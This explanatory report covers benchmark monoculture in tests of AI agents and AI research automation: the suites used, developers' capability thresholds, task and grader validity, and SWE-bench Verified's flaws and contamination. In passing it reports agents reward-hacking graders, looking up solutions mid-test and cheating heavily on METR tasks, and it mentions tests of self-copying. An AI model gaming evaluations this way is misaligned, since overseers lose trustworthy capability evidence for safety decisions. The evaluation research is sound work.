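# Benchmark monoculture in evaluations of AI agents and AI research automation

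## The tests, the safety decisions they inform and the meaning of monoculture

Benchmark monoculture occurs when supposedly separate assessors rely on the same few test suites, so that a flaw in one suite affects all their conclusions. The term applies here to tests of AI agents, which are language models that use tools over many steps, and especially to tests of how much AI research these agents can do on their own. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute run these tests around the release of a model. A handful of suites recur in their reports: SWE-bench and its variants, RE-Bench, HCAST, MLE-bench, PaperBench and Cybench.

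Developers use the suites' results as part of the evidence for whether a model can do, or greatly speed up, the work of AI researchers. Once a model can, their published safety policies call for stronger security and closer oversight. The fear is that AI systems will help build better AI systems faster than anyone can check them, and that this feedback loop will bring every other danger from AI sooner.

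### How an agentic evaluation runs

In an older kind of AI test, the model answers a question and a program compares the answer with a key. An agentic evaluation gives the model a task to carry out, more like a work trial.

In a SWE-bench task, the model receives a report of a real fault in open-source software and access to a sealed-off computer that holds the code as it stood before the fault was repaired. The model works through a scaffold, the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions during a test. The model writes a command, the scaffold runs it and returns the output, and the model writes the next command. This can continue for hundreds of rounds, until the model submits its work or reaches its limit on time or text. SWE-bench then grades the work with unit tests, short programs that check whether the repaired code behaves as it should. Graders in other suites check for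 a secret string, measure how fast a program runs, or use a second language model to mark the work against a list of criteria.

The final score is often the share of tasks that the model passes, but it depends on choices the evaluator makes, such as how many attempts the model gets at each task. If a model solves a task in 30% of independent attempts, its chance of at least one success in five attempts is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%.

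Elicitation is the effort evaluators make to get a model's best performance. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the largest AI developers, lists the usual methods in *Frontier Capability Assessments*: better prompts and scaffolds, more computing time for reasoning, and versions of the model with weaker safety training, so that evaluators don't mistake a refusal for an inability. The Forum warns that a model that fails a test with today's tools may pass it with later ones, so no amount of elicitation can permanently rule out a capability.

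### The six suites

Researchers at Princeton University and the University of Chicago released SWE-bench in 2023. Its tasks are bug reports and feature requests from public Python projects. In 2024, OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that human programmers had screened. Both are public, but SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor from Scale AI, is only partly public.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, made two of the suites. RE-Bench is a published set of seven open-ended problems in machine-learning engineering, such as making a training program run faster. HCAST is a larger collection of software, machine-learning, cybersecurity and reasoning tasks that take skilled people from a minute to more than eight hours. Most of these tasks are private, meaning METR has not published their text or solutions. METR uses the tasks mainly to calculate a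 model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which METR predicts the model will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%.

OpenAI created and published MLE-bench and PaperBench. In MLE-bench, an agent enters 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model. In PaperBench, the agent must reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers, writing all the code itself.

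Cybench, from a team led by Stanford University researchers, is a public set of 40 hacking exercises taken from competitions for people. Companies and governments both use it to judge what an agent can do unaided, so this report includes it even though it has little to do with AI research.

### What the policies count as automated AI research

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer's safety policy requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each have at least one for AI research, but they define these thresholds differently, though they give them similar names.

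OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a category for AI Self-Improvement. In the April 2025 version, a model reaches the High level if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with what those researchers had in 2024. The level above, Critical, is for fully automated AI research. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) placed all three models of that family below High. Four months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra meets the High threshold, the first model released outside the company to do so, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

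Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a threshold for automated research and development that can be met in two ways. The first is for the company's models to be able to replace all its research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, which Anthropic takes to mean within a factor of five. The second is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions to research, and also at twice the fastest rate it has seen without such contributions over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to bring still greater acceleration if it continues.

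"Twice the rate" means two years of progress in one, and that progress compounds. Anthropic's illustration starts from a year in which computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each grow threefold, for a combined factor of 9. A year at double speed therefore brings a factor of 9 × 9, or 81, rather than 18.

In April, Anthropic concluded in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview that the model did not cross this threshold. In November, METR published its outside *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold by 15 July, although it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. Days later, Anthropic told American financial regulators that it had met the threshold. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Anthropic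 based this statement on expected future models and the overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Its system card for its newest model, dated the day before the filing, still put that model below the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the system card concerns a single model and the filing concerns the direction of the company's research.

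Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which also governs Google DeepMind's models, defines two levels of capability in AI research and development. "ML R&D acceleration level 1" applies to a model whose use in AI development has made progress substantially faster than its historical rate. "ML R&D automation level 1" applies to a model that could do all the work of any Google team engaged in improving AI capabilities, at roughly comparable total cost. Google recommends stricter protection against theft for the automation level, reasoning that a thief with enough computing power could use such a model to reach far more dangerous capabilities quickly.

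None of these definitions contains a test score. They describe a company's productivity, its staffing or the speed of a whole field, and no suite measures any of those directly. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will settle whether a model has passed a threshold. Google relies on what it calls early warning evaluations, with alert levels set to trigger before a model reaches the threshold, but it also allows its staff to use information about how much AI is speeding up their own work. So the policies allow evidence from outside the suites. The suites can show, with less time and effort, that a model is still far from a threshold.

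### How failing a test can be evidence of safety

A rule-out test measures an ability that a model would need in order to be dangerous, so failing the test is evidence that the model is safe, though passing it proves little. The Frontier Model Forum calls this reasoning "bottleneck assessment" and gives RE-Bench as an example.

Suppose a company wants to know whether a new model could replace its research engineers. Its staff decide that any replacement must be able to find out why a slow training program is slow and fix it within a working day. They give the model this job 20 times, with good tools, and it fails every time. If they are right about the requirement, and the model really cannot do the job, then it cannot replace an engineer. If it instead succeeds 18 times out of 20, the staff have learned that it meets one requirement. Research engineers also decide which experiments are worth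 running and notice when a result is suspiciously good, and the staff tested neither of these skills.

Even twenty failures in a row show only that the model's success rate is below about 14%, by the usual 95% standard. That figure accounts only for chance. Running more trials would not correct for a clumsy scaffold, or for a task that a model could fail and still be dangerous. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges both problems and adds that two models with different strengths might together get past an obstacle that stops each of them alone.

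When a model overcomes every obstacle that the experts have named, the usual next step is to add safeguards as a precaution or to run more realistic and more expensive tests. A suite is therefore most useful for ruling out an ability while models still score poorly on it. The suite is saturated once scores are so close to the upper limit that it can no longer distinguish between models or show that an ability is missing.

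Developers also use suites to compare a new model with an older one that they have already judged safe. If the new model scores consistently lower, they may infer that it is safe too. The Frontier Model Forum mentions SWE-bench as a common choice for this when the concern is autonomy. Developers can make this inference without a theory of what a dangerous model must be able to do, but it depends on their having judged the older model correctly, and that judgment may have come from the same suite.

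### When a score means what it seems to mean

All this reasoning assumes that the result of a task shows whether an agent has the ability being tested. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) divides this assumption into two conditions. Task validity holds when an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to measure. Outcome validity holds when a pass from the grader means that the agent completed the task.

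Both kinds of validity fail in practice, even in popular suites. τ-bench, a test of customer service, includes requests that an airline's agent should refuse, such as changing a ticket that does not allow changes. Zhu and colleagues found that a program that returned empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks, because doing nothing left the bookings in the correct state. This is a failure of task validity, since the program could pass without any ability to apply the airline's rules. KernelBench tests the writing of fast code for graphics chips. Its grader tried too narrow a range of inputs and overstated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points, which is a failure of outcome validity. Of the ten popular suites the team examined, seven had flaws in task validity and seven had flaws in outcome validity.

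Scores can also go wrong because of how a model came by its answer:

- Training contamination is the exposure of a model during training to a test's tasks or answers.
- Solution lookup is finding a task's answer with tools while the test is running, for instance online or, as was possible in KernelBench, in memory that the test software had failed to clear.
- Reward hacking is raising the score by exploiting the scoring method without doing the intended task, for example by tampering with the clock that times a program.

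These problems need different remedies. Cutting the internet connection stops most lookup but not contamination. Neither new tasks nor an isolated computer fixes a grader that an agent can fool.

For a rule-out test, the direction of an error matters more than its size. Errors that lower scores are the dangerous ones, because they make a capable model look incapable. They can come from impossible tasks, tools that break halfway through, or graders that reject correct answers over their format. Shortcuts and lenient graders raise scores, so a developer who believes those scores will be too careful. Inflated scores also do some harm by saturating a suite too early.

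### What makes a monoculture

The term "monoculture" comes from farming, where it means a single crop grown over a wide area, all of which one disease can destroy. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan applied the term to automated decisions in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), a mathematical paper about employers who screen applicants with the same algorithm. The paper shows that these employers can make worse hires overall than if each had judged separately, even if nothing goes wrong with the algorithm and it is more accurate than any employer's own judgement. An employer who loses the algorithm's first choice to a rival gets the algorithm's second choice, when an independent judgement might have found someone better.

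That result depends on competition for a limited pool of applicants, which has no equivalent when two organisations test the same AI model. The older and simpler worry about crop monoculture does apply to benchmarks: many parties depend on one thing, and it may have a defect that none of them has noticed.

Benchmark monoculture, as the term is used here, requires that several assessors present their judgements as separate and that those judgements depend on the same suite. The suite's popularity is not enough. One way to check for dependence is to suppose that the suite's scores were wrong. An assessor who reported the scores but decided on other grounds could keep the same conclusion. An assessor who argued "the model fails RE-Bench, so it cannot replace our engineers" would have to reassess the model, as would everyone else who had made that argument.

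Assessors can share tasks, graders, human baselines or scaffolds without sharing a whole suite, and each brings its own kind of error. Assessors who share tasks also share any faulty instructions and leaked answers. A shared grader repeats the same marking mistakes everywhere, even across different suites if the same language model marks them. A human baseline is the measured time or score of skilled people on the same tasks. If those people were unusually slow, or had little reason to hurry, every claim that a model matches the experts will overstate the model's ability. A weak scaffold makes models look less able than they are on any suite run with it.

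Two organisations that run Cybench with their own scaffolds share its exercises and answer key, but not each other's mistakes in elicitation. Organisations often use their own scaffolds, and the Frontier Model Forum complains that developers implement and score the same benchmarks inconsistently, which makes their results hard to compare. The inconsistency is useful to anyone worried about monoculture, because assessors who get different scores on the same tasks have a reason to find out why.

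## Which organisations have relied on which suites

Few AI developers publish tests of whether their models could automate AI research. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of powerful technology, compared the safety tests that eight developers had published for their 2025 models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind reported testing for autonomous AI research, while Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba did not. Any monoculture in these tests therefore involves three companies and the outside bodies that examine their models.

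### The developers

Google DeepMind relies most heavily on a single suite. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) uses RE-Bench as the evidence that the model is below both of Google's thresholds for AI research. The score was far below the alert level, so the company concluded that the model could not do the work of a research team, and therefore could not substantially speed up AI progress either. Google DeepMind left out two of the seven tasks because they need internet access. It ran the other five with a slightly modified version of METR's scaffold and took its human baseline from METR's original study. A mistake by METR in the tasks, the scaffold or the baseline could therefore have affected both of Google's conclusions.

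In 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic ran the hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified to test whether a model could do a wide range of software jobs that take a person two to eight hours. Anthropic treated this ability as a checkpoint below a more serious threshold. To test for the threshold itself, it relied on two suites of AI research tasks that it had built.

By November 2025 these tests were becoming less useful for ruling out the next threshold, which at that time was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher. Anthropic could easily rule it out for models that scored below certain levels, but it reported that Claude Opus 4.5 had roughly reached those levels. Anthropic still concluded that the model fell short of the threshold, partly because none of the 18 employees it surveyed, all heavy users of the model, thought it could do such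 a job. A faulty SWE-bench score would probably not have changed that conclusion.

Anthropic also ran Cybench, but its policy had no formal threshold for hacking ability, so no verdict of that kind depended on the result.

OpenAI has changed its tests the most. For GPT-5, in August 2025, the Future of Life Institute lists six tests of AI self-improvement, among them SWE-bench Verified, MLE-bench and PaperBench. When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026, it had a new set of five, and MLE-bench was the only one of the three left, in a heavily revised form. The other four tests ask a model to:

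- find the causes of 41 real bugs in OpenAI's own research experiments
- write fast code for the company's own hardware
- shorten the training of a small language model
- improve an existing open-source model through further training.

OpenAI wanted longer and more realistic tasks, and some of its older tests had become saturated or contained problems that no model could solve under the test conditions.

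OpenAI kept the new set for its next major model. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares the model's result on the debugging test with an "indicative threshold" for the High level of self-improvement. OpenAI still uses MLE-bench as evidence, but it now relies a good deal on a test that only it can run.

In cybersecurity, OpenAI retired its internal hacking challenges as saturated and adopted four public benchmarks: ExploitBench, ExploitGym, SEC-bench Pro and SRE-Bench. Based on these, internal tests and the work of outside experts, OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra had reached the highest of the company's cyber capability levels. If other developers adopt the same four benchmarks, they could share more cybersecurity tests than they did before.

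The companies also share suppliers. The Future of Life Institute records that Irregular, a security company, helped Anthropic write 23 private hacking challenges. Irregular has also tested both GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra for OpenAI on three suites of its own. If Irregular misjudges what makes an attack difficult, the error may affect both companies' results even though they share no public suite.

METR has a similar position in AI research. Google DeepMind uses METR's RE-Bench. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, on the tasks it uses to measure time horizons, many of which come from HCAST. It did not trust the resulting estimate because the model had cheated so often, and based its judgement on other evidence.

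### The British and American institutes

In late 2024, the British and American governments' AI Safety Institutes jointly tested two models before release. They tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the autumn (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) and OpenAI's o1 in December (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). According to NIST, the American standards agency that houses the US institute, the two ran "separate but complementary tests". The British institute is now called the AI Security Institute, and the American one is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

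The American institute used public suites. It tested hacking with Cybench and AI development with MLAgentBench, a set of machine-learning experiments. None of the three developers listed MLAgentBench among its 2025 tests of AI research. The British institute relied more on private tasks. It gave o1 47 hacking challenges, of which 32 were private and 15 came from public sources. When it tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it compared results on public and private tasks. This is one way to check for training contamination, since a model that saw the public tasks in training should do unusually well on them.

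The choice of tasks affected the findings. On Cybench, o1 did better than every earlier model compared. On the British challenges, the best earlier model beat o1 at one difficulty level and tied with it at another. Some of this difference may be chance, because there were so few tasks. Still, the Cybench results alone would have suggested that o1 was the best of the group at hacking, and the British results give a reason to doubt that.

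US AISI and UK AISI used different tasks but the same simple agent design. Both had only a short period of access and spent far less on each task than a human expert would have cost, so they warned that their results might understate what the models could do. The early version of o1 also had trouble calling tools. Both institutes adjusted their agents to help it recover, and they cautioned that a version better adapted to tools might score higher. Any weakness that remained in the agents would therefore have affected both sets of scores.

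The US institute replaced Cybench's agents and fixed bugs in some of its challenges. Those bugs may still affect other assessors' scores. For the test of o1, specialists from the institute, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency reviewed the model's attempts and commented on how realistic the tasks were.

The institutes gave their early findings to the developers, who decided whether the models were safe to release. Both reports tell readers not to treat the results as an answer to that question.

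CAISI still uses public suites. Its staff members Hamin and Edelman searched its past test records for cheating. Their *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* lists SWE-bench Verified and Cybench among CAISI's benchmarks, along with CVE-Bench, an internal test in which an agent exploits known software flaws. CAISI also published a comparison of DeepSeek's models with American ones in September 2025, followed by evaluations of other Chinese models.

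When two models are compared on the same test, a broken task usually lowers both scores, so the ranking is more trustworthy than either score alone. Contamination is an exception, because the answers may be in only one developer's training data.

Britain's AISI has continued to write its own tests. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes tasks in three areas of autonomy: skills a model would need before it had dangerous abilities, simplified AI research, and simplified versions of a model copying itself to other computers. Its hacking tasks range from novice to expert level. In 2026 it tested GPT-5.6 Sol on expert-level challenges and on attacks against simulated computer networks, including a 32-step attack on a company's network. OpenAI also describes a new British test, ImpossibleMLEBench, which gives a model machine-learning tasks with impossibly high target scores to check whether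 it cheats. Although its name recalls MLE-bench, it measures a model's honesty under pressure more than its skill.

AISI's testing software is more widely used than its tasks. The institute released Inspect, a code library for building and running tests of AI models, which is free for anyone to use. A companion collection, Inspect Evals, contains ready-to-run versions of public benchmarks, including SWE-bench and Cybench. The American institute built its Cybench agents on Inspect, and xAI used Inspect in its cyber tests of Grok 4, which included Cybench. So although AISI prefers its own tasks, it has made the common benchmarks easier for others to run. Shared software removes accidental differences between testers, and its many users are likely to notice most faults, but a fault they all missed would affect all their results.

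### How far the sets of tests overlap

The table below shows confirmed uses of the six suites. "Decision" means the developer used the suite as part of its evidence about a capability threshold. "Reported" means the developer published a score without tying it to a threshold. "Outside" means an organisation other than the developer ran the test. "Dropped" means the developer removed the suite from a set that once included it. A blank means no report cited here confirms the use, but the organisation may still have used the suite, since organisations do not publish every test they run.

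| Assessor, models and date | SWE-bench | RE-Bench | HCAST | MLE-bench | PaperBench | Cybench | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US institute: Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, late 2024 | | | | | | outside | US AISI and UK AISI |
| UK institute: the same two models, late 2024; GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | | | | | | | US AISI and UK AISI; OpenAI |
| Google DeepMind: Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, 2025 | | decision | | | | | Future of Life Institute; Google DeepMind |
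| OpenAI: GPT-5, August 2025 | decision | | | decision | decision | | Future of Life Institute |
| Anthropic: Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, September to November 2025 | decision | | | | | reported | Future of Life Institute; Anthropic |
| CAISI: various models, since 2025 | outside | | | | | outside | Hamin and Edelman |
| OpenAI: GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, July to September 2026 | dropped | | | decision | dropped | | OpenAI; OpenAI |
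| METR: GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | | | outside | | | | OpenAI |

SWE-bench is the only suite that two developers used as evidence about a threshold, and OpenAI has since dropped it. MLE-bench and PaperBench, which OpenAI made, appear only in OpenAI's rows.

One simple measure of the overlap between two organisations is the number of suites both used divided by the number at least one used. In 2025 OpenAI used SWE-bench, MLE-bench and PaperBench, while Anthropic used SWE-bench and Cybench, so they shared one suite out of four, an overlap of 25%. Google DeepMind's overlap with either company was zero. Anthropic and CAISI had the highest overlap, 100%, because both used SWE-bench and Cybench and no other suite of the six. If the tasks in those two suites were flawed, CAISI's scores would be a poor check on Anthropic's.

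The overlap between OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests depends on which tests are counted. OpenAI used six tests of AI research for GPT-5, and Anthropic used three for Claude Sonnet 4.5, excluding its staff survey. The companies shared only one of the eight distinct tests, SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI ran 477 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, while Anthropic ran only a hard subset.

The developers' tests for biological weapons risk overlapped more than their tests of AI research. In the Future of Life Institute's comparison, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all used virology questions from the nonprofit SecureBio and questions from or based on LAB-Bench, a public test of practical biology. The American institute also used LAB-Bench on both of the models it tested in 2024.

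### The wider evidence on shared benchmarks

Concern about relying on too few tests predates AI agents. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch et al., 2021) studied which datasets machine-learning researchers used from 2015 to 2020. It found that researchers working on the same kind of problem were increasingly concentrating on fewer datasets, and that a few elite institutions had produced many of the most used datasets.

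In contrast, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) found in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* that few benchmarks were widely used among leading commercial AI developers. They collected the 231 benchmarks that 11 developers featured when announcing 139 models in 2025. Of these, 63.2% (about 146) were each used by only one developer, and 38.5% appeared in the announcement of only one model. They describe the result as a fragmented landscape that makes models hard to compare.

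This is good evidence against the claim that the whole industry runs the same few tests. It is weaker evidence about the judgements in the table, because Baack and colleagues were studying how companies present their models to the public. They read press releases and company blogs and deliberately left out model cards, the technical documents in which developers usually report safety tests. A company writing an announcement has reason to pick tests that make its model look good, and different models look good on different tests. A safety team has other needs, such as a test with a human baseline or one hard enough to show that an ability is missing, and there may be far fewer tests of that kind.

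The two kinds of document feature different tests. Of the six suites in the table, only SWE-bench, in its Verified version, is among the 15 most popular benchmarks in the announcements. Most of the other 14 test mathematics or general knowledge.

Developers can also depend heavily on a few common benchmarks even when most benchmarks have a single user. Suppose 11 developers all rely on the same three benchmarks and each adds five that nobody else uses. Of their 58 benchmarks, 55 (95%) have a single user, and any two developers share only 3 of the 13 they use between them, an overlap of 23%. These counts do not show which scores would have changed a decision. If all 11 developers base their decisions on the common three, a flaw in one of those can mislead them all.

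*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered more than 100,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. For 98.2% of the combinations of a model and a benchmark, only one party had reported a result. This figure is better evidence that outsiders seldom repeat a developer's test than that organisations use a variety of benchmarks, because it would also be true if every developer ran SWE-bench on only its own models. When several organisations reported the same measure for the same model, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases.

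## SWE-bench Verified and why OpenAI stopped reporting it

In February 2026, 18 months after releasing SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it and advised other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons: many of the tests rejected correct solutions, and models had seen some of the answers in training. Both problems affect everyone who runs the benchmark.

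### How a bug report becomes a task

Each task begins with an issue (a bug report or feature request) in one of 12 Python projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Someone has already resolved the issue with a pull request, a proposed code change that comes with new unit tests. The agent sees the issue and the code from before the change, but not the tests.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes two sets of tests. The "fail-to-pass" tests fail on the old code and pass after the human fix, so they check that the agent has solved the problem. The "pass-to-pass" tests pass both before and after the fix, so they check that the agent hasn't broken anything else. The agent gets credit only if every test in both sets passes.

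Making realistic tasks this way takes little work, because programmers have already written the problem, a solution and the tests. But they wrote the tests to check one particular fix, and an issue can often be resolved in several ways. In a task from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, a user points out that the library ignores a setting called `copy` and asks whether they have missed something. The project's developers decided to retire the setting. The hidden test therefore passes only if the code gives a warning in the exact words they agreed on while discussing the pull request, a discussion the agent cannot see.

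### How 1,699 problems became 500

To remove tasks like this one, OpenAI had 93 software developers review 1,699 problems drawn at random from SWE-bench. Three developers rated each problem from 0 to 3 on how badly the issue was underspecified and on how likely the fail-to-pass tests were to reject valid solutions. OpenAI discarded any problem that received a 2 or a 3 from any of them.

The reviewers flagged 38.3% of the problems for vague descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests. OpenAI removed 68.3% of the sample for these and other faults, which left about 540 problems. It kept as many as possible of the problems that would take a programmer more than an hour, then chose the rest at random to reach 500.

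The best score for GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time, rose from 16% on the original suite to 33.2% on the new one. Part of the rise came from easier tasks, as fewer than 10% of the new set would take over an hour, compared with about 22% of the original. But scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as one would expect if OpenAI had removed impossible tasks at every level, so the original suite had understated models' abilities.

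### Its place in safety assessments

That was a safety problem for OpenAI, whose Preparedness Framework then had a Model Autonomy category. The ability to complete software tasks unaided was a key part of that category's Medium level, and SWE-bench was one of several tests OpenAI used to track that ability. A suite full of impossible tasks could have hidden that a model had reached the Medium level.

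OpenAI warned in 2024 that models trained on internet text had probably seen the tasks, and that the suite covered only a narrow part of the Medium risk level. It also pointed out how much scores depended on the scaffold. On SWE-bench Lite, an easier subset of the original suite, GPT-4 scored from 2.7% to 28.3% depending on the scaffold.

Anthropic's autonomy evaluations of Claude Opus 4.5 used only a "hard subset" of SWE-bench Verified. Such a subset is small, since OpenAI's reviewers estimated that only 45 of the 500 tasks would take more than an hour. In a set of 45 tasks, three faulty ones can move a score by almost seven percentage points.

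Anthropic gave some weight to small margins, noting that the model had only just reached the limit for an easy rule-out. But it did not expect these evaluations to matter much in future. It had promised a sabotage risk report for every later model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, so it would no longer need to judge precisely which side of the threshold a model was on.

### The audit of February 2026

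In the six months before OpenAI's announcement, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were causing the remaining failures. It selected the 138 problems that o3, one of its older models, had not solved consistently in 64 independent runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every flaw they reported.

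They found serious faults in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%). In 49 of these (35.5% of the 138), the tests were too narrow and required details of one particular solution. In 26 (18.8%), the tests were too wide and checked for features that the task description did not mention. The other seven had various other faults.

One of the narrow tests comes from pylint, a tool for checking Python code. Pylint includes a program called pyreverse that draws diagrams of how software is organised. A user complained that pyreverse ignored type hints, which indicate what kind of value a variable holds. If the code labelled `a` as a string, the user wanted the diagram to show that.

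The programmer who fixed this wrote a new function called `get_annotation`, and the test file begins by importing it by name. The issue never mentions that name. Suppose an agent makes pyreverse read type hints correctly but calls its function `read_hint`. When the grader runs the test file, Python cannot find `get_annotation` and stops with an error before checking any diagrams, so the agent fails the task even if all its diagrams are right.

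A task from SymPy, a mathematics library, has the opposite fault. The original pull request fixed three issues, but the task describes only one of them. The tests cover all three, so models often make the requested fix and still fail.

The 59.4% figure covers only tasks that OpenAI chose because o3 had trouble with them, so it does not apply to the whole suite. The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of the 500, which is still more than the 5–10% estimated earlier by Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs many benchmarks. Epoch AI now labels the suite "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. The true share of faulty tasks may be higher than 16.4%, since OpenAI did not audit the other 362. Their tests are unlikely to be too strict, because o3 passed them consistently, but some may be too lenient.

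If the 82 faulty tasks were all impossible, no model could score above 83.6%. The best score was already 80.9%, which would have left almost no room to show improvement. However, GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible.

### What the models remembered

One of those 31 tasks comes from Django, a toolkit for building websites. The task's tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description does not explicitly specify. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1 and decided to include it.

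OpenAI then looked for contamination in three models: its own GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. For each task, GPT-5 received the description, the human fix and the tests, and had 15 turns to get the tested model to reveal details that model had not been given. A judge model rated how much each reply revealed. A second judge checked the worst cases to make sure GPT-5 had not given the answer away, and OpenAI's staff reviewed the examples the company published.

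All three models could reproduce the human fix or details of the task description for some tasks. Given a fragment of one description, GPT-5.2 named the right class and method and wrote the condition that the fix had added. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted word for word a comment from the code that another fix had changed. Given only a task's ID number, Gemini 3 Flash returned details of both the description and the fix.

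This is strong evidence that all three models had seen some of the tasks, but it does not show how much this raised their scores. OpenAI gave examples but did not report how many tasks each model could recite. A model that recalls a fix after 15 turns of prompting may not use that memory in an ordinary attempt. The Django case is more informative because GPT-5.2 used what it remembered during an ordinary attempt.

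The three companies trained their models separately and didn't share scaffolds or results. But many developers train on the same open-source code, so the companies' scores on SWE-bench Verified can still contain the same error.

### Errors in opposite directions

Unfair tests lower scores and contamination raises them. These errors don't reliably cancel out, because the size of each depends on the model.

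Suppose a model can solve 90% of the 418 tasks in which OpenAI found no fault, and none of the 82 faulty ones. It passes 376 tasks and scores 75.2%. If it has also memorized enough to pass 31 of the faulty tasks, its score rises to 81.4%. A second model that can solve 97% of the 418 tasks and has memorized nothing gets about the same score, even though it is better at programming.

Remembering a task from training is especially helpful on the unfair tasks, where skill alone may not be enough. OpenAI concluded that rising scores increasingly reflected models' exposure to the benchmark during training.

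If a developer carefully removed the tasks from its training data, its model would not benefit from contamination but would still have to pass the unfair tests. The model would look weaker than an equally capable rival, and the developer might wrongly take that as evidence of safety.

Evaluators can also lower scores by accident. When Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, test environments and text limits in February 2026, models did significantly better on the same suite. Epoch runs 484 of the 500 tasks because the others do not work reliably on its systems. CAISI's staff have caught agents looking up solutions on this suite. To prevent this, Epoch cuts off internet access and deletes the project's later history, where an agent could find the human fix.

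### Evidence that the tests are better than the audit suggests

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) found far fewer unfair rejections. Four maintainers, the programmers who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed 296 AI-agent fixes from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. Among the 31 fixes the automated grader had failed, which covered 27 issues, the maintainers found a valid fix for only one issue. With so few issues, the true rate could be as high as about 19%, still far below 59.4%.

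The two results conflict less than they appear to. OpenAI's reviewers checked whether a task's tests could reject a correct solution. METR's maintainers judged solutions that agents had written, many of which may have been wrong whether or not the tests were fair. The maintainers also applied a higher standard, since they could reject a working fix because of its style. METR covered only three projects, scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, while OpenAI's main examples of unfair tests come from other projects. As models improve, they should make fewer ordinary mistakes, so unfair tests will account for a larger share of the remaining failures.

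METR's main result is that maintainers would have accepted only about half of the fixes that the grader passed, after an adjustment for the maintainers' own strictness. To measure that strictness, METR also showed them human-written fixes that the projects had already accepted, without saying who wrote them. The maintainers approved only 68% of these, so METR divided each model's approval rate by 0.68, which turned 34% into 50%. The models' adjusted scores were on average 24 percentage points lower than their scores from the grader.

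Some of the rejected fixes had poor style, but others did not solve the problem or broke other parts of the code. So the tests can be too lenient as well as too strict. METR does not conclude that the models could not write acceptable fixes. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, while human programmers usually revise their changes after review, and METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems.

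Anthropic continued to report SWE-bench Verified. Its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, published six weeks after OpenAI's announcement, gives results for SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and two other variants, and separately discusses contamination of the SWE-bench tests. An evaluator who suspects contamination can still use a suite by applying memorisation filtering, which means removing the tasks whose answers the model seems to remember and recalculating the score. If a new model keeps its lead over an older one on the remaining tasks, memorisation probably does not explain the lead.

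A strict filter would discard some legitimate solutions, because the human fixes in METR's sample changed only about 17 lines on average, and a good programmer could write nearly the same lines without having seen them. A filter could also miss contaminated solutions, since a model may have memorized one useful detail, such as the name `edit_only`, and written the rest of the code differently. Filtering also doesn't fix unfair tests.

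### SWE-bench Pro and its graders

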